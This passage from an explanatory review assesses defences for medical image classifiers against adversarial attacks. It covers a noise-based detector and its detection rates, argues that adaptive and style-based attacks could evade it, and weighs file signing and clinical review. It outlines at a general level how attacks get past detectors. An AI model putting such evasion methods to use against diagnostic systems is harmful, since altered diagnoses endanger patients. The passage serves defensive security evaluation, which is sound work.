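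Adding noise might change the predicted probability of pneumonia from 92% to 90% for a genuine X-ray, and from 20% to 85% for an attacked one. A detector that flags changes of more than 10 points would then flag only the attacked X-ray. The noise has little effect on the original picture but disrupts the attack's carefully arranged changes.

The tests covered chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks. Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, were limited to changes of at most 1% of the brightness range. The fourth, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that changes the network's classification. The table averages the results over the networks and datasets.

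| Attack | Attacked images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| BIM | 95.1% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 95.4% | 2.5% |

The overall averages are 94.8% and 3.0%. Detection varied from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain scans. These rates exclude images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. When the researchers included all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection fell to 86.1%. Some of the missed attacks had not changed the diagnosis, so the drop is less serious than it sounds.

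Even a 3% false alarm rate would be a burden in a hospital. If one image in 10,000 had been attacked, the detector would flag about 300 genuine images for every attacked one.

Part of the paper's explanation also seems mistaken. Adding noise to a clean image produced a mean squared difference of 0.001, while adding it to the attack pattern alone produced 0.225. The researchers take this as evidence that noise affects the attack much more than the image. But adding the same noise to anything should produce a difference equal to the noise's variance, which is 0.03² = 0.0009. The higher figure may come from patterns they had magnified 30 times for display.

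#### The claim that no adaptive attack is possible

In their conclusion, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, but they report no attempt to craft one. Their attacks also stop as soon as the diagnosis flips, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the diagnosis back.

Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated two detectors that rely on noise. "The Odds are Odd" claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for one of them, on pixel changes of up to 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues made attacked images whose class scores matched those of ordinary images from another class, and detection fell to 17% in one setting and 10% in another. When they also required the scores to match on average under random noise, the detector caught none of the images, and all of them fooled the classifier.

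These experiments used CIFAR-10 and allowed larger pixel changes than the radiology study, so they don't prove that its detector would fail, but they do make the claim of impossibility untenable. A fair test would give the attacker the noise level and threshold, and let them search for a wrong diagnosis that stays stable under noise. The detector might still catch many attacks when pixel changes are bounded at 1%, which would be useful.

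The radiology study included no style-based attack. It concedes that the detector would be weaker against patches, because faint noise hardly changes them, but argues that patches are easy to see on a scan. Faint noise also does little to disrupt a broad style change, which can be much less obvious than a patch. Noise of 3% moves each pixel by about 8 brightness levels, but its average over 10,000 pixels is usually below 0.1 level. If an attack has brightened a lung by 20 levels, almost all of that shift remains after the noise is added. Xu and colleagues' style attack had already evaded "The Odds are Odd" on CIFAR-10 without any adaptation.

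Another type of detector flags images unlike the training data. Dong and colleagues describe one that models the features of clean medical images and rejects any image whose features deviate too far from them. This might catch a crude style attack, but it might also reject genuine scans from a new machine. A useful test would include both kinds of image, along with attacks designed to keep an image's features within the normal range.

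### Provenance checks and clinical review

A hospital can also check whether anyone has altered the file, without analysing the picture. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel, and signs it with a secret key. Before classification, another system recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so the check works equally well against faint noise and a complete change of style.

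A signature protects an image only from changes made after signing. It would stop an intruder who alters X-rays on their way to the classifier, unless the intruder has the key. It would not stop the eye doctor in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario, who attaches a pattern to the camera lens, because the camera would sign the altered photograph as genuine. It also would not stop an insurer that controls both the files and the classifier and skips the check. Hospitals also compress and resize images for legitimate reasons, so each approved step needs its own signed record.

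The relevant adaptive test is a security exercise in which testers try to alter an image before it is signed, steal a key, imitate an approved processing step, or get the classifier to accept an unsigned file. High detection rates on adversarial images can't replace this exercise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that many of the systems hospitals use to store and send images lack modern security features, so basic file protection may be a better first step than a noise detector.

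Clinicians can help catch an attack even though the Jekyll and mammogram studies found them unreliable at spotting forged images. If an attack preserves the label, a competent clinician who reads the image independently should reach the original diagnosis and disagree with the classifier. The clinician should read the image before seeing the classifier's answer, which might otherwise influence the reading.

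Having clinicians read every image would remove much of the benefit of automated screening, but having them read a random sample can still expose repeated fraud. If they independently read 5% of images, they have about a 64% chance of reading at least one of 20 altered images, but they would probably miss a single altered image.

Clinical review can fail when the attack changes the visible signs of disease, because the clinician may make the same mistake as the classifier. Earlier scans, symptoms or a repeat scan could reveal the mistake if they don't match the altered image. To test this defence, researchers would need to give clinicians images optimised to mislead both them and the classifier, along with the usual patient records, and measure how often the final diagnosis was wrong.
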